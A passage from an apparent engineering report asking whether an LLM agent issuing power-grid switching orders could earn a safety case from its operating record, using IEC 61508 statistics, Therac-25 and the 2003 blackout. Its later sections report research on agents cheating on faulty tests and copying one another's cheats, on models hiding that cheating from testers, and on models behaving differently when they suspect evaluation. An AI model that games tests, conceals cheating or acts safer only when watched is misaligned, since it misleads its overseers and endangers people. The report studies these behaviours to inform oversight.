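The order also addresses equipment that its owner cannot fully inspect or control. The new standards excuse a company from certain requirements if its system cannot meet them, as in NERC's example of a "black box" device with few settings. The company then chooses its own equally effective alternative. FERC objected that companies would be granting themselves exceptions without reporting them. It approved the standards but directed NERC to write criteria for the exception, require companies to report using it, and send FERC a yearly summary. A company that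 could not monitor changes to a rented AI model might want to use this exception, and it would then have to explain why to NERC or a regional body.

### What NERC and FERC have done about AI

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treated AI mainly as support for human operators. The paper is advisory, so it set no criterion for admitting an agent that issues its own orders.

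Grid organisations have since taken a similar view. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator that manages about 90 percent of Texas's electric load, finds that LLMs' probabilistic nature and the limited amount of text they can consider at once restrict their reliability in critical applications, but describes them as promising supportive tools under expert oversight. Models have improved considerably since then, but greater capability does not by itself give a reviewer a list of actions to study. In March 2026, Texas RE (2026) held an industry session on examples of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce the risks.

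The binding measures of 2026 that respond most directly to the growth of AI concern its electricity use. On July 16, FERC ordered NERC to develop mandatory standards for "computational loads", which include data centres (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*). These facilities are large and sensitive to changes in voltage and frequency, so many of them could disconnect at once after a disturbance and leave the grid with far more generation than demand. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). A data centre that runs the control-room agent's model could fall under the resulting standards because of the power it draws, regardless of the orders the agent sends to the grid.

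## The proven-in-use argument

The reviewer of a remedial action scheme does not need to know how often it will malfunction, because studies show that the grid would survive a malfunction. Where no study can show that the consequences would be limited, engineers may rely on a component's operating history instead. If thousands of copies of a valve controller have run for years without a dangerous failure, the next copy is probably safe too, even if nobody knows how its developers worked. Engineers call such a component "proven in use".

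The argument would suit the maker of the control-room agent because an LLM does not fit the development techniques that IEC 61508 prescribes. An operating record covers only what the agent did, regardless of how it was developed.

### What IEC 61508 requires

Developers normally show that a component is sufficiently free of systematic faults by following route 1S, which means meeting every applicable requirement of the standard. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* describes the alternative, route 2S, for components that were developed in some other way but have a lot of operating experience.

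The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the conditions "very demanding". At a minimum, the user needs a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. The user also needs records of hours in service and every firmware revision, evidence of the manufacturer's quality controls, and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable with the old. A supplier may do the assessment, but the user remains responsible for it.

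If the new conditions of use differ from the old in any way, the 2000 edition requires analysis and testing to show that hidden systematic faults are unlikely enough for the SIL in question. Omron lists this requirement among the edition's conditions, along with a sufficient statistical basis for any claimed failure rate. Assessors must also consider how complex and novel the item is and what its failure could cause.

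For software, an advisory annex in IEC (2000) lets users add up operating hours from several sites only if every site ran the identical version, received a similar pattern of inputs and had an effective system for reporting failures. The annex is meant mainly for operating systems, compilers and similar products. IEC (2016) is a separate specification on reusing existing software in safety functions.

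### The five premises

Behind these conditions is an argument with five premises:

1. The item is the same one that earned the record.
2. Its new demand profile, meaning the mix and frequency of situations it meets in service, matches the old one.
3. The demands in the record are independent enough to count separately.
4. People noticed and recorded the dangerous failures.
5. The record is long enough for the target.

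Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, gives a hypothetical case in which several of them fail together. A supplier has 100 temperature sensors in service, all running version 1.4 of its software. They have accumulated over half a million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. The maker of a supporting chip then discontinues it. The replacement executes every instruction exactly as the old chip did, so the supplier does not change the software and sells the new sensor to another plant.

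Extreme heat occurred only in emergencies in the earlier plants, but in the new one it occurs for a few hours every day, which is still within the sensor's specification. The new chips raise error signals more often in the heat, sometimes four at once. The third time this happens, the software's log overflows and the sensor stops. It fails about once every two weeks, whereas SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in a little over eleven years. The earlier plants had never exposed the fault because they shut down after each emergency, and the restart emptied the log.

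The software had not changed, but the sensor was no longer the same item and it faced different demands. Failure detection was also doubtful, because the part that failed was the log that should have recorded the failure. Once the supplier repairs the fault, the new version has no operating record of its own. This gives suppliers an incentive to log little and repair nothing, because a competitor that does so can more easily show a long, clean history.

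According to Ladkin, the 2010 edition requires the old use to be "sufficiently similar" to the new one, and an assessor could have accepted the sensor on that basis. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist on identical distributions of inputs. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old service but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail in the new service, even though the two sets of inputs are almost the same.

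Taken literally, their rule would exclude nearly every claim, since no two plants are identical. Engineers accept "similar" for a mechanical valve because a valve that works at 40 °C will almost certainly work at 41 °C. They can't assume the same of software, because one changed input can send a program down a different path. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that nobody knew how to measure the stress a setting places on software, or therefore how to convert a record from one setting to another. An assessor who accepts "similar" is therefore making a judgement they cannot check by calculation.

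Some relevant inputs may be unknown even to the developers. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured their assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Runs count as separate trials only if they are independent. In an example from IEC's annex, a program has completed 7.5 million runs, but the assessor judges that only one in every hundred meets the statistical conditions. That leaves 75,000 trials, so the lowest failure probability the record can support is a hundred times higher than if every run counted. Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter about an operating system, because it retains information as it runs. They would count everything from start-up to shut-down as a single trial, so a computer that ran for a year without restarting would supply one trial rather than 8,760 hours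 of evidence. Software that returns to a known starting state after each task avoids this problem.

Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures could, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

If staff notice only half of all dangerous failures, a clean record must be twice as long to support the same claim. If they notice one in ten, it must be ten times as long. According to Analog Devices, failures are commonly missed because a backup hides them, nobody reports those with minor consequences, or a glitch disappears before anyone can reproduce it. The operating hours may also be inflated if a supplier counts spares sitting in a storeroom.

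### How long the record has to be

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt). This probability falls to 5 percent when λt is about 3, so a system with a true rate above 3/t would run for t hours without a dangerous failure less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/t the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate.

The SIL 1 ceiling of 10⁻⁵ an hour therefore requires 300,000 failure-free hours. The control-room agent would take about 34 years to accumulate those hours in one room, or about four months in 100 rooms, and would handle about 625,000 requests either way. The SIL 4 ceiling of 10⁻⁸ requires 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years in one room and 340 years in 100 rooms.

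IEC's own table is ten times stricter because it uses the lower edge of each band, so SIL 1 requires 3 million hours. Analog Devices suggests this may be because the item could be only one part of a safety function and should use only a tenth of that function's allowance. The rule also depends on the confidence level. At 99 percent it becomes 4.6/t, and the agent would need 52 years in one room for the same ceiling. At 70 percent, which the car industry's standard accepts, it becomes 1.2/t, and the agent would need 14 years.

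A failure does not end the calculation, but it raises the bound. The table shows the record needed for the SIL 1 ceiling at 95 percent confidence:

| Dangerous failures in the record | Upper bound on the rate | Hours needed | One control room | 100 control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/t | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 | 4.74/t | 474,000 | 54 years | 6½ months |
| 2 | 6.30/t | 630,000 | 72 years | 9 months |

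If the agent issued its first dangerous order just before reaching 300,000 hours, the bound would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. The company would then need another 174,000 hours without one, or about two and a half months in 100 rooms. That assumes the company leaves the agent unchanged, but it would surely want to correct the cause of an order that could have killed someone. The corrected agent would be a new version, so the count would return to zero. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to avoid restarting the count. A repair may introduce a worse fault, and another long period without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence that it has not.

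Even a good agent may not pass at the first attempt. An agent whose true failure rate is at the ceiling has only a 5 percent chance of completing 300,000 hours without a failure. If its rate is ten times lower, the chance rises to 74 percent. A company that expects to pass therefore needs an agent with a failure rate well below the ceiling.

### Why testing cannot show very high dependability

In 1993, two papers examined how much this kind of evidence could show. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate. After watching the program run for some period without failing, the observer should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. If the control-room agent completed one clean year in one room, the observer would give it a 50 percent chance of a second and about a 9 percent chance of ten more. The observer would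 have to see a billion hours without failure before giving a program an even chance of another billion.

Repairing faults during the test improves reliability less and less as the test goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

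Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Voting among several less reliable programs, as in the obstacle detector for driverless trains, does not avoid the problem, because testers would still have to show that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli suppose that each program fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour and that coincident failures occur at 10⁻⁷, about a thousand times the rate that independence would predict. Even at that rate, a century of testing would most likely show no coincident failure. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson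 ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict.

These results apply most strongly to targets such as SIL 4. Butler and Finelli class rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ an hour as "moderate reliability", a range that includes the SIL 1 ceiling. They also allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. The control-room agent handles only about two requests an hour. If it could answer a test request in one minute, 100 copies would finish 625,000 requests in just over four days. Judging the answers at five minutes each would still take about 29 working years, and the test requests would have to resemble real ones.

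Civil aviation authorities kept their very strict safety target but decided not to apply failure probabilities to software, and instead judged how developers had worked. Littlewood and Strigini don't think this is enough to demonstrate that the software meets the target. They also mention British nuclear guidance, which forbids assuming that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so plant designers must provide any further protection separately. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* rejects statistical evaluation of software more broadly, arguing that it rests on unwarranted assumptions.

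### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/t rule uses only the operating record, whereas Bayesian inference can also use what else the assessor knows. The assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates (the prior), then revises them using the record. However, hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience may favour the product.

Conservative Bayesian inference limits what the assessor has to justify. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that the assessor states only beliefs supported by strong evidence. The calculation then covers every prior consistent with those beliefs and gives the least favourable result.

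Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident, before the control-room agent enters service, that its failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶ an hour, ten times better than the SIL 1 ceiling. The assessor does not specify how the other 10 percent is spread over higher rates. In the least favourable case, the agent fails either at exactly 10⁻⁶ an hour or just above the ceiling of 10⁻⁵, where an agent that exceeds the ceiling is hardest to detect. The odds that it meets the ceiling start at 9 to 1 and are multiplied by e^(0.000009t) after t hours without a failure. They reach 19 to 1, or 95 percent confidence, after about 83,000 hours.

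| Prior confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁶ or better | Clean hours needed for 95 percent confidence in the SIL 1 ceiling | One control room | 100 control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 327,000 | 37 years | 4½ months |
| 80 percent | 173,000 | 20 years | 10 weeks |
| 90 percent | 83,000 | 9½ years | 5 weeks |

Prior confidence of 90 percent thus shortens the required record by a factor of about 3.6, but at 50 percent the required record is slightly longer than under the 3/t rule. The assessor must also be confident of a failure rate below the ceiling. An assessor who is 90 percent confident only that the agent meets the ceiling gains nothing from a clean record in the worst case, because a good agent's rate could be just below the ceiling and a bad agent's just above it, making a clean record almost equally likely for both.

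Salako and Muhammad instead ask how likely the software is to get through a given number of future demands. Under their formula, after one clean year in one room, the assessor who started at 90 percent could claim at least a 96.5 percent chance of another, while the observer with no prior opinion could claim only 50 percent. Most of the difference comes from the prior, which would have supported 89 percent before the year began. In the worst case here, a bad agent fails about once every 16 months, so it quite often survives the first year but has a substantial chance of failing in the second.

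According to Salako and Muhammad, 90 percent confidence could come from successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process, including the team's expertise. Each piece of evidence has to support the specific rate in the prior. The assessor also must not use the same operating hours both to form the prior and as the new record.

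Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much confidence a good process justifies in its next product. If the process has succeeded on all n of its earlier products, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 percent takes eight successes. Here, a success is a product with a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁶ an hour, and showing that by the 3/t rule takes 3 million failure-free hours for each product. The earlier products must also resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of that resemblance.

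The method therefore helps with modest targets when there is good evidence besides the record, as there might be for a small program that mathematicians have largely proved correct. It does not remove the obstacle at SIL 4. If the assessor were 90 percent confident that the failure rate was one-tenth of the SIL 4 ceiling, the agent would still need about 9,500 years without failure in one room.

### Therac-25: a record that the hardware had earned

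The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

For the Therac-25, AECL reused software from earlier machines, including the Therac-20, which also had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to stop the beam if its set-up was unsafe. AECL left out much of this hardware and relied on the software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded any remaining software errors, partly on the ground that the programs had been extensively tested under field conditions.

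One of the faults appeared when an operator entered the wrong type of beam and corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the program did not register it. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same fault in the Therac-20. Students there had been entering treatments in unusual ways, and the machine had often blown fuses. Its protective circuits had prevented potentially fatal overdoses, so the fault had only led to maintenance work.

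The old record thus failed on detection, because a count of injured patients would have been zero even though the software had been failing for years. The item had also changed, since the record came from the software and interlocks together and AECL moved only the software to the new machine. A longer record would have been more misleading, because it would have increased confidence in the software while the hardware continued to mask its failures. To use those years properly, an assessor would have had to count every time an interlock acted or a fuse blew, and then find out why.

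### The alarm program of 2003

The alarm program that failed at FirstEnergy before the 2003 blackout had previously run for more than three million hours across all installations without triggering the fault, a manager at its supplier, GE Energy, reportedly said. Even if the supplier's figure is accurate, it supports a fairly modest claim about the program's reliability.

Three million hours without a failure give an upper bound of 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, or one in about 114 years for each installation. On the day before the blackout, the program would just have met IEC's table for SIL 1, or the SIL 2 ceiling under the more lenient reading. If 100 control rooms had used it, a rate of 10⁻⁶ would have produced nearly one failure a year among them. The failure on August 14 was therefore consistent with the record, and counting it raises the bound only to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

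The average also doesn't show that the program was more likely to fail in some hours than in others. The fault depended on a rare coincidence in the timing of alarms, which is more likely when many alarms arrive together. Suppose that one hour in 1,000 is that busy. The record then contains 3,000 relevant hours, and the bound for those hours is 10⁻³, a thousand times worse than the overall figure. Operators also need their alarms most in those hours. Earlier failures may have gone unnoticed, since an alarm program that has failed looks much the same as one with no alarms to report.

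A failure rate also does not measure consequences. FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped while lines were going out of service, and a blackout followed. If it had stopped on a mild night with every line in service, the staff might have restarted it and filed a report. Either event would add one failure to the record. To estimate the harm beforehand, an assessor would have had to study what the operators could still see and do without their alarms, and how soon they would need to notice a problem to protect the grid.

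## Why an operating record says less about an LLM agent

No control-room LLM agent has an operating record like the alarm program's three million hours. A company seeking evidence today would probably start with published tests of how often current models fail at ordinary tasks. It would soon need an operating record too, but each premise of the proven-in-use argument is harder to satisfy for an LLM agent than for a valve controller.

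### What reliability measurements show

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions, which they draw from engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether an agent that repeats a task gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, data arrive in a different format or someone rewords the request.
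- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

The Princeton team turned these into twelve metrics and tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The team used 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times.

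Over those two years accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the 15 on τ-bench. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, it succeeded in 79.5 percent of attempts and broke no rules in 93.6 percent. Its outcome consistency was 0.829, on a scale where 1 means each task always succeeds or always fails and 0 means each succeeds half the time.

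*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used much easier questions. The Google team wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The team also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. The same five models averaged 86 percent on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower, fell from 91.2 percent on a single try to 63.0 percent on the stricter one.

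The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on a single try and 92.4 percent when all 16 tries had to be right. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have given 16 right answers only about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Repeating the other questions, however many times, would not reveal these systematic failures.

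The SIL 1 ceiling allows the control-room agent one dangerous failure in 208,000 requests. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on these easy questions, 2.2 percent or one in 45, is about 4,600 times that limit. GPT-5.5's failure rate on τ-bench, about one in five, is more than 40,000 times the limit.

These ratios do not show how far the agent would miss the ceiling, because they count every benchmark error, and most of the agent's errors would only cause a delay or an order that staff have to rewrite. An agent that erred once in 45 requests could still meet the ceiling if fewer than one in 4,600 of its errors endangered a crew, but nobody has measured that share. The benchmark could also overstate or understate the agent's error rate on switching requests. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which raises the error rates, and 73 percent of the wrong answers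 came from misreading images. But each question needed one answer and no tools, whereas a switching request takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the order.

Even a perfect score would support only a weak claim about reliability. By the 3/t rule, which works for trials as well as hours, 544 different questions answered without an error support a claim of at most one error in about 180. Counting all 3,264 answers as separate trials would lower that limit only to one in about 1,100.

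### Same item: a model replaced overnight

Suppose the control-room agent has run in 100 control rooms for four months and accumulated 300,000 hours without a dangerous order, just enough to support a claim that it meets the SIL 1 ceiling. The vendor then replaces the model with a newer one under the same name. The company's records show no change, because CIP-010 covers only what is on the company's own equipment. It is unclear how much of the operating record still applies to the agent with its new model.

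In 2026, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so Kelly and colleagues had to leave the older model out of their results. Customers may have had plenty of notice, but a program that still requested the old model would have received answers from the new one.

The new model will often be better on average. Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4 percent of the Google team's questions right on a single try, against 85.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. But a new model can still mishandle a kind of request that its predecessor handled well, and if such requests are rare, the failures will barely affect the average.

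On the strict view, which Littlewood and Strigini take of repairs, the count of clean hours restarts at zero with the new model. A more lenient assessor might use the old record as evidence about the new model and apply conservative Bayesian inference. The old record gives limited help, because the method depends on prior confidence in a rate well below the ceiling, such as 10⁻⁶ an hour, and 300,000 clean hours justify only about 26 percent confidence in such a rate. A record of 3 million clean hours would justify 95 percent, but 100 rooms would need almost three and a half years to collect it. If the assessor were also 95 percent sure that the new model was no worse than the old one, the combined confidence that the new model met that rate would be about 90 percent. The new model would then need 83,000 clean hours of its own, or about five weeks in 100 rooms.

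The company could check whether the new model is no worse by replaying old requests through it. In four months, 100 rooms produce about 625,000 requests. If the two models wrote different orders for 1 percent of them, staff would have 6,250 cases to judge, which would take one person about 13 weeks at five minutes each. Replay is less informative when the agent sends a crew a question, because the stored reply is to the old model's question, and the new model might have sent a different one or none.

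The model is also only one part of the agent. The company or vendor may change the agent's instructions, its tools or the documents it reads, and a small change can greatly affect its behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each contained one faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. In one comparison, 4 of 68 agents cheated under these instructions, and 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions also stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Both groups used the same model, but agents in the first group belonged to teams whose shared record was still empty, while those in the second worked alone.

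The usual remedy is to freeze the whole system, including the model's weights, instructions and tools. A strict freeze would also have to cover the computers that run the model. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness in the models' word choice wherever the vendor allowed it, but results still varied between runs. They attribute the remaining variation to sources such as rounding and the number of other requests a shared server is processing.

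Freezing a model can leave it less secure. If someone discovers a message that makes the frozen model ignore its instructions, the company can either install a corrected version and lose the operating record, or keep the record and the known flaw. A filter outside the model might block that particular message, but an attacker can reword it, and adding the filter also changes the system that the record covers.

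The other constraint is how long each version stays in service. In a year, 100 rooms collect 876,000 hours, which is more than enough for the SIL 1 ceiling. The SIL 2 ceiling requires 3 million hours, so if the vendor retires each version after a year, 100 rooms will never collect enough hours on any one version. A company that ran its own copy of a downloadable model could keep the same version for as long as it liked, but the version's flaws would remain too.

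### Same demand profile: open-ended requests and attackers

Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. That requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are currently ill-defined for LLM agents, which may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that their designers did not list. Performance can vary a good deal with the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives its overall consistency as 0.84 on the structured tasks of τ-bench and 0.61 on the open-ended tasks of GAIA.

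The control-room agent has a narrower job, but its requests still arrive as free text, and it is hard to tell which of them are alike in ways that affect whether the agent fails. In one of the Google team's question families, on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which drew 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three questions tested the same skill and together drew 11 failures in 324 attempts. An assessor who had seen only those three could reasonably have judged the fourth "sufficiently similar".

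The best way to correct for ordinary variation is to sort the record by kind of request, then adjust for how often each kind occurs at the new site. Suppose two crews share a line in 1 percent of the recorded requests, or 6,250 out of 625,000, and none of these led to a dangerous order. The 3/t rule then limits the failure rate for these requests to about one in 2,080. In the old control rooms, they could therefore add at most one dangerous order per 208,000 requests of all kinds, which is exactly the ceiling. At a new company where they make up 10 percent of requests, the bound rises to one in 20,800, ten times the ceiling, so the company would need more experience with shared lines first. This method covers only the kinds of request that someone has thought to label, and the agent would have to pass anything unfamiliar to the staff.

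No such adjustment works against an attacker, who searches for inputs that make the agent fail and can then repeat them at will, however rare they were in the past. Suppose a certain wording always makes the agent misread a work permit, and no crew used it in 625,000 requests. The bound from the record still holds for ordinary crews. But if someone takes over a contractor's email account and sends that wording once a week, the agent will issue 52 dangerous orders a year, about 600 times the SIL 1 ceiling.

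Attackers also exploit conventional control software, but an LLM agent is easier to attack because it receives both instructions and data as text. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements, and a company should likewise treat security as a separate claim with its own evidence. For example, it could accept requests only from verified senders and only in a fixed format, which would leave an attacker far fewer inputs to choose from. It could also hire people to attack the agent. If they find nothing in two weeks, that is mildly reassuring, but someone else might still find a weakness in a year.

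### Independence: a hundred copies of one model

Four months in 100 rooms count as 34 years in one only if each room provides separate evidence. The agents all run the same model and so share its faults, but that alone does not invalidate the calculation. Identical relays also share design faults, and operating in 100 rooms tests shared faults under 100 different sets of conditions. The calculation fails for events that affect every room at once, such as the introduction of a new form that all the contractors use or a change to a file of notes that all the agents read. For such an event, 100 rooms running for 3,000 hours provide only 3,000 hours of evidence. The upper bound on its rate is 10⁻³ an hour, a hundred times the SIL 1 ceiling, and a single event could lead to a dangerous order in every room.

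Most cases lie between full independence and a shared event. A statistical correction for clustered samples gives a rough estimate of how much evidence is lost. If the correlation between rooms is ρ, then n rooms count as about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 100 rooms count as about nine, and the four months of operation are equivalent to 3.1 years in one room instead of 34. Nobody has measured ρ for control rooms, but Kelly and colleagues found values between 0.09 and 0.20 among their top 12 models for failures on related questions within one model.

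Agents that read each other's work may become less independent the longer they run. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and some repeated the main comparisons with five other commercial models. In the team experiments, agents could open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted. In most of these team experiments, the file also showed whether the system had accepted each piece.

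| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7 percent |
| Team record held only honest work | 4 percent |
| Team record held a cheat marked as accepted | 94 percent |
| Team record held a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34 percent |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70 percent |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an empty record | 32 percent |

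In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. After three rounds, cheating reached 30 percent where the honest agents said nothing and 12 percent where they posted warnings about the faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

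The results may not apply directly to a control room. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident outside the laboratory in which undesired behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. It adds that the strength of the effect is unclear, because agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

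Suppose the control-room agents share a log of completed orders. One agent releases a line after hearing from only one of the two crews. The second crew happens to have finished, so nobody is hurt, and the log lists the order as completed. Other agents may treat this as acceptable practice. The shortcut may spread to agents in dozens of rooms before a line goes live while a crew is still working on it. Until then, each room's months without an accident will look like independent evidence.

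In Vaid's results, 39 percent of fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's written notes cheated on the new problem, close to the 32 percent among agents that had started with an empty record. This suggests that a company could partly fix the problem by starting every request in a new session and giving the agent a plain list of open work permits instead of other agents' past orders. Vaid also recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

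Using models from several vendors would add less independence than it seems to, because different models tend to fail on the same questions. In question families where at least three models failed, one question accounted for an average of 61 percent of the failures, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. Each vendor's model would also need its own operating record.

Agents can make the same choice at the same time without any contact. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four LLM agents decided in each round whether to draw on a shared resource of limited capacity. The smaller models overloaded it in 54 percent of rounds and the larger ones in 73 percent. Agents choosing at random, with odds matched to the capacity, would have overloaded it in 26 to 31 percent. The game is a toy, the models are now old, and the comparison by size is not fully controlled.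 Still, agents in neighbouring control rooms might all choose the same calm weekend for maintenance, and an operating record from rooms far apart would not show that danger.

### Noticing the failures

A wrong switching order from an LLM agent can look just like a right one. Models in the Google team's test seldom expressed doubt when they answered incorrectly. According to the AI judge that reviewed the failures, OpenAI's models hedged on 7 percent of the questions they failed, Google's on 14 percent and Anthropic's on 39 percent. In about 40 percent of cases the answer was a near miss, with one wrong element or a count off by one. In a 20-step switching order, a near miss could be a single wrong switch number.

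Asking the agent how sure it is helps somewhat in identifying its failures. In a random pair of one success and one failure by GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, the success has the higher stated confidence 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Staff who reviewed only the orders the agent was unsure about would miss many of the bad ones.

An agent's own account of its work is also weak evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models rarely admitted it. AISI treats its count as a lower bound because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. Testers can also record cheating as success. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes an audit of the GAIA tests that found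 many cases where an agent had gone straight to a website that hosts the answers.

Other failures go unnoticed because the outcome is fine. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that skips an identity check for a caller who turns out to be the real customer. Suppose the control-room agent forgets to check for a second crew in one request out of 1,000, and that a second crew is still working in one of every 100 such cases. The agent would then give a dangerous order once in 100,000 requests, or about once every five and a half years in one control room. A company that counted skipped checks would expect to see one about every three weeks.

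The most useful way to repair the operating record is therefore to count a missing check as a failure even when no harm follows. By that rule, the Therac-20's blown fuses would have counted as failures. The company would need a log of every tool the agent used, kept where the agent could not alter it. The company can also measure how well its staff notice errors by adding known faulty orders to the ones they review, while making sure that the system never issues them. If staff catch 45 out of 60, they notice about three-quarters of such errors, and a clean record has to be a third longer to support the same claim than if they noticed every error.

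### A further premise: the agent behaves in service as it does under test

A valve responds to pressure the same way whether it comes from a test rig or an emergency. The engineers who wrote the proven-in-use rules had no reason to state this assumption. An LLM agent, however, may notice signs in its inputs that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Some of these signs are mundane, such as the file paths containing the benchmark's name that agents in the GAIA tests received before Princeton's audit.

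AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives earlier AISI results for Claude Opus 4.6. That model correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test would therefore not remove all the runs in which it recognizes one.

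Tests can greatly underestimate an agent's failure rate if it behaves more safely when it suspects a test and is less suspicious in real service. Suppose the control-room agent makes a dangerous mistake once in a million requests when it suspects a test, and once in 10,000 when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test requests, testers will measure about one failure in 200,000, close to the SIL 1 ceiling. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of real requests, it will fail about once in 11,000, or 18 times as often.

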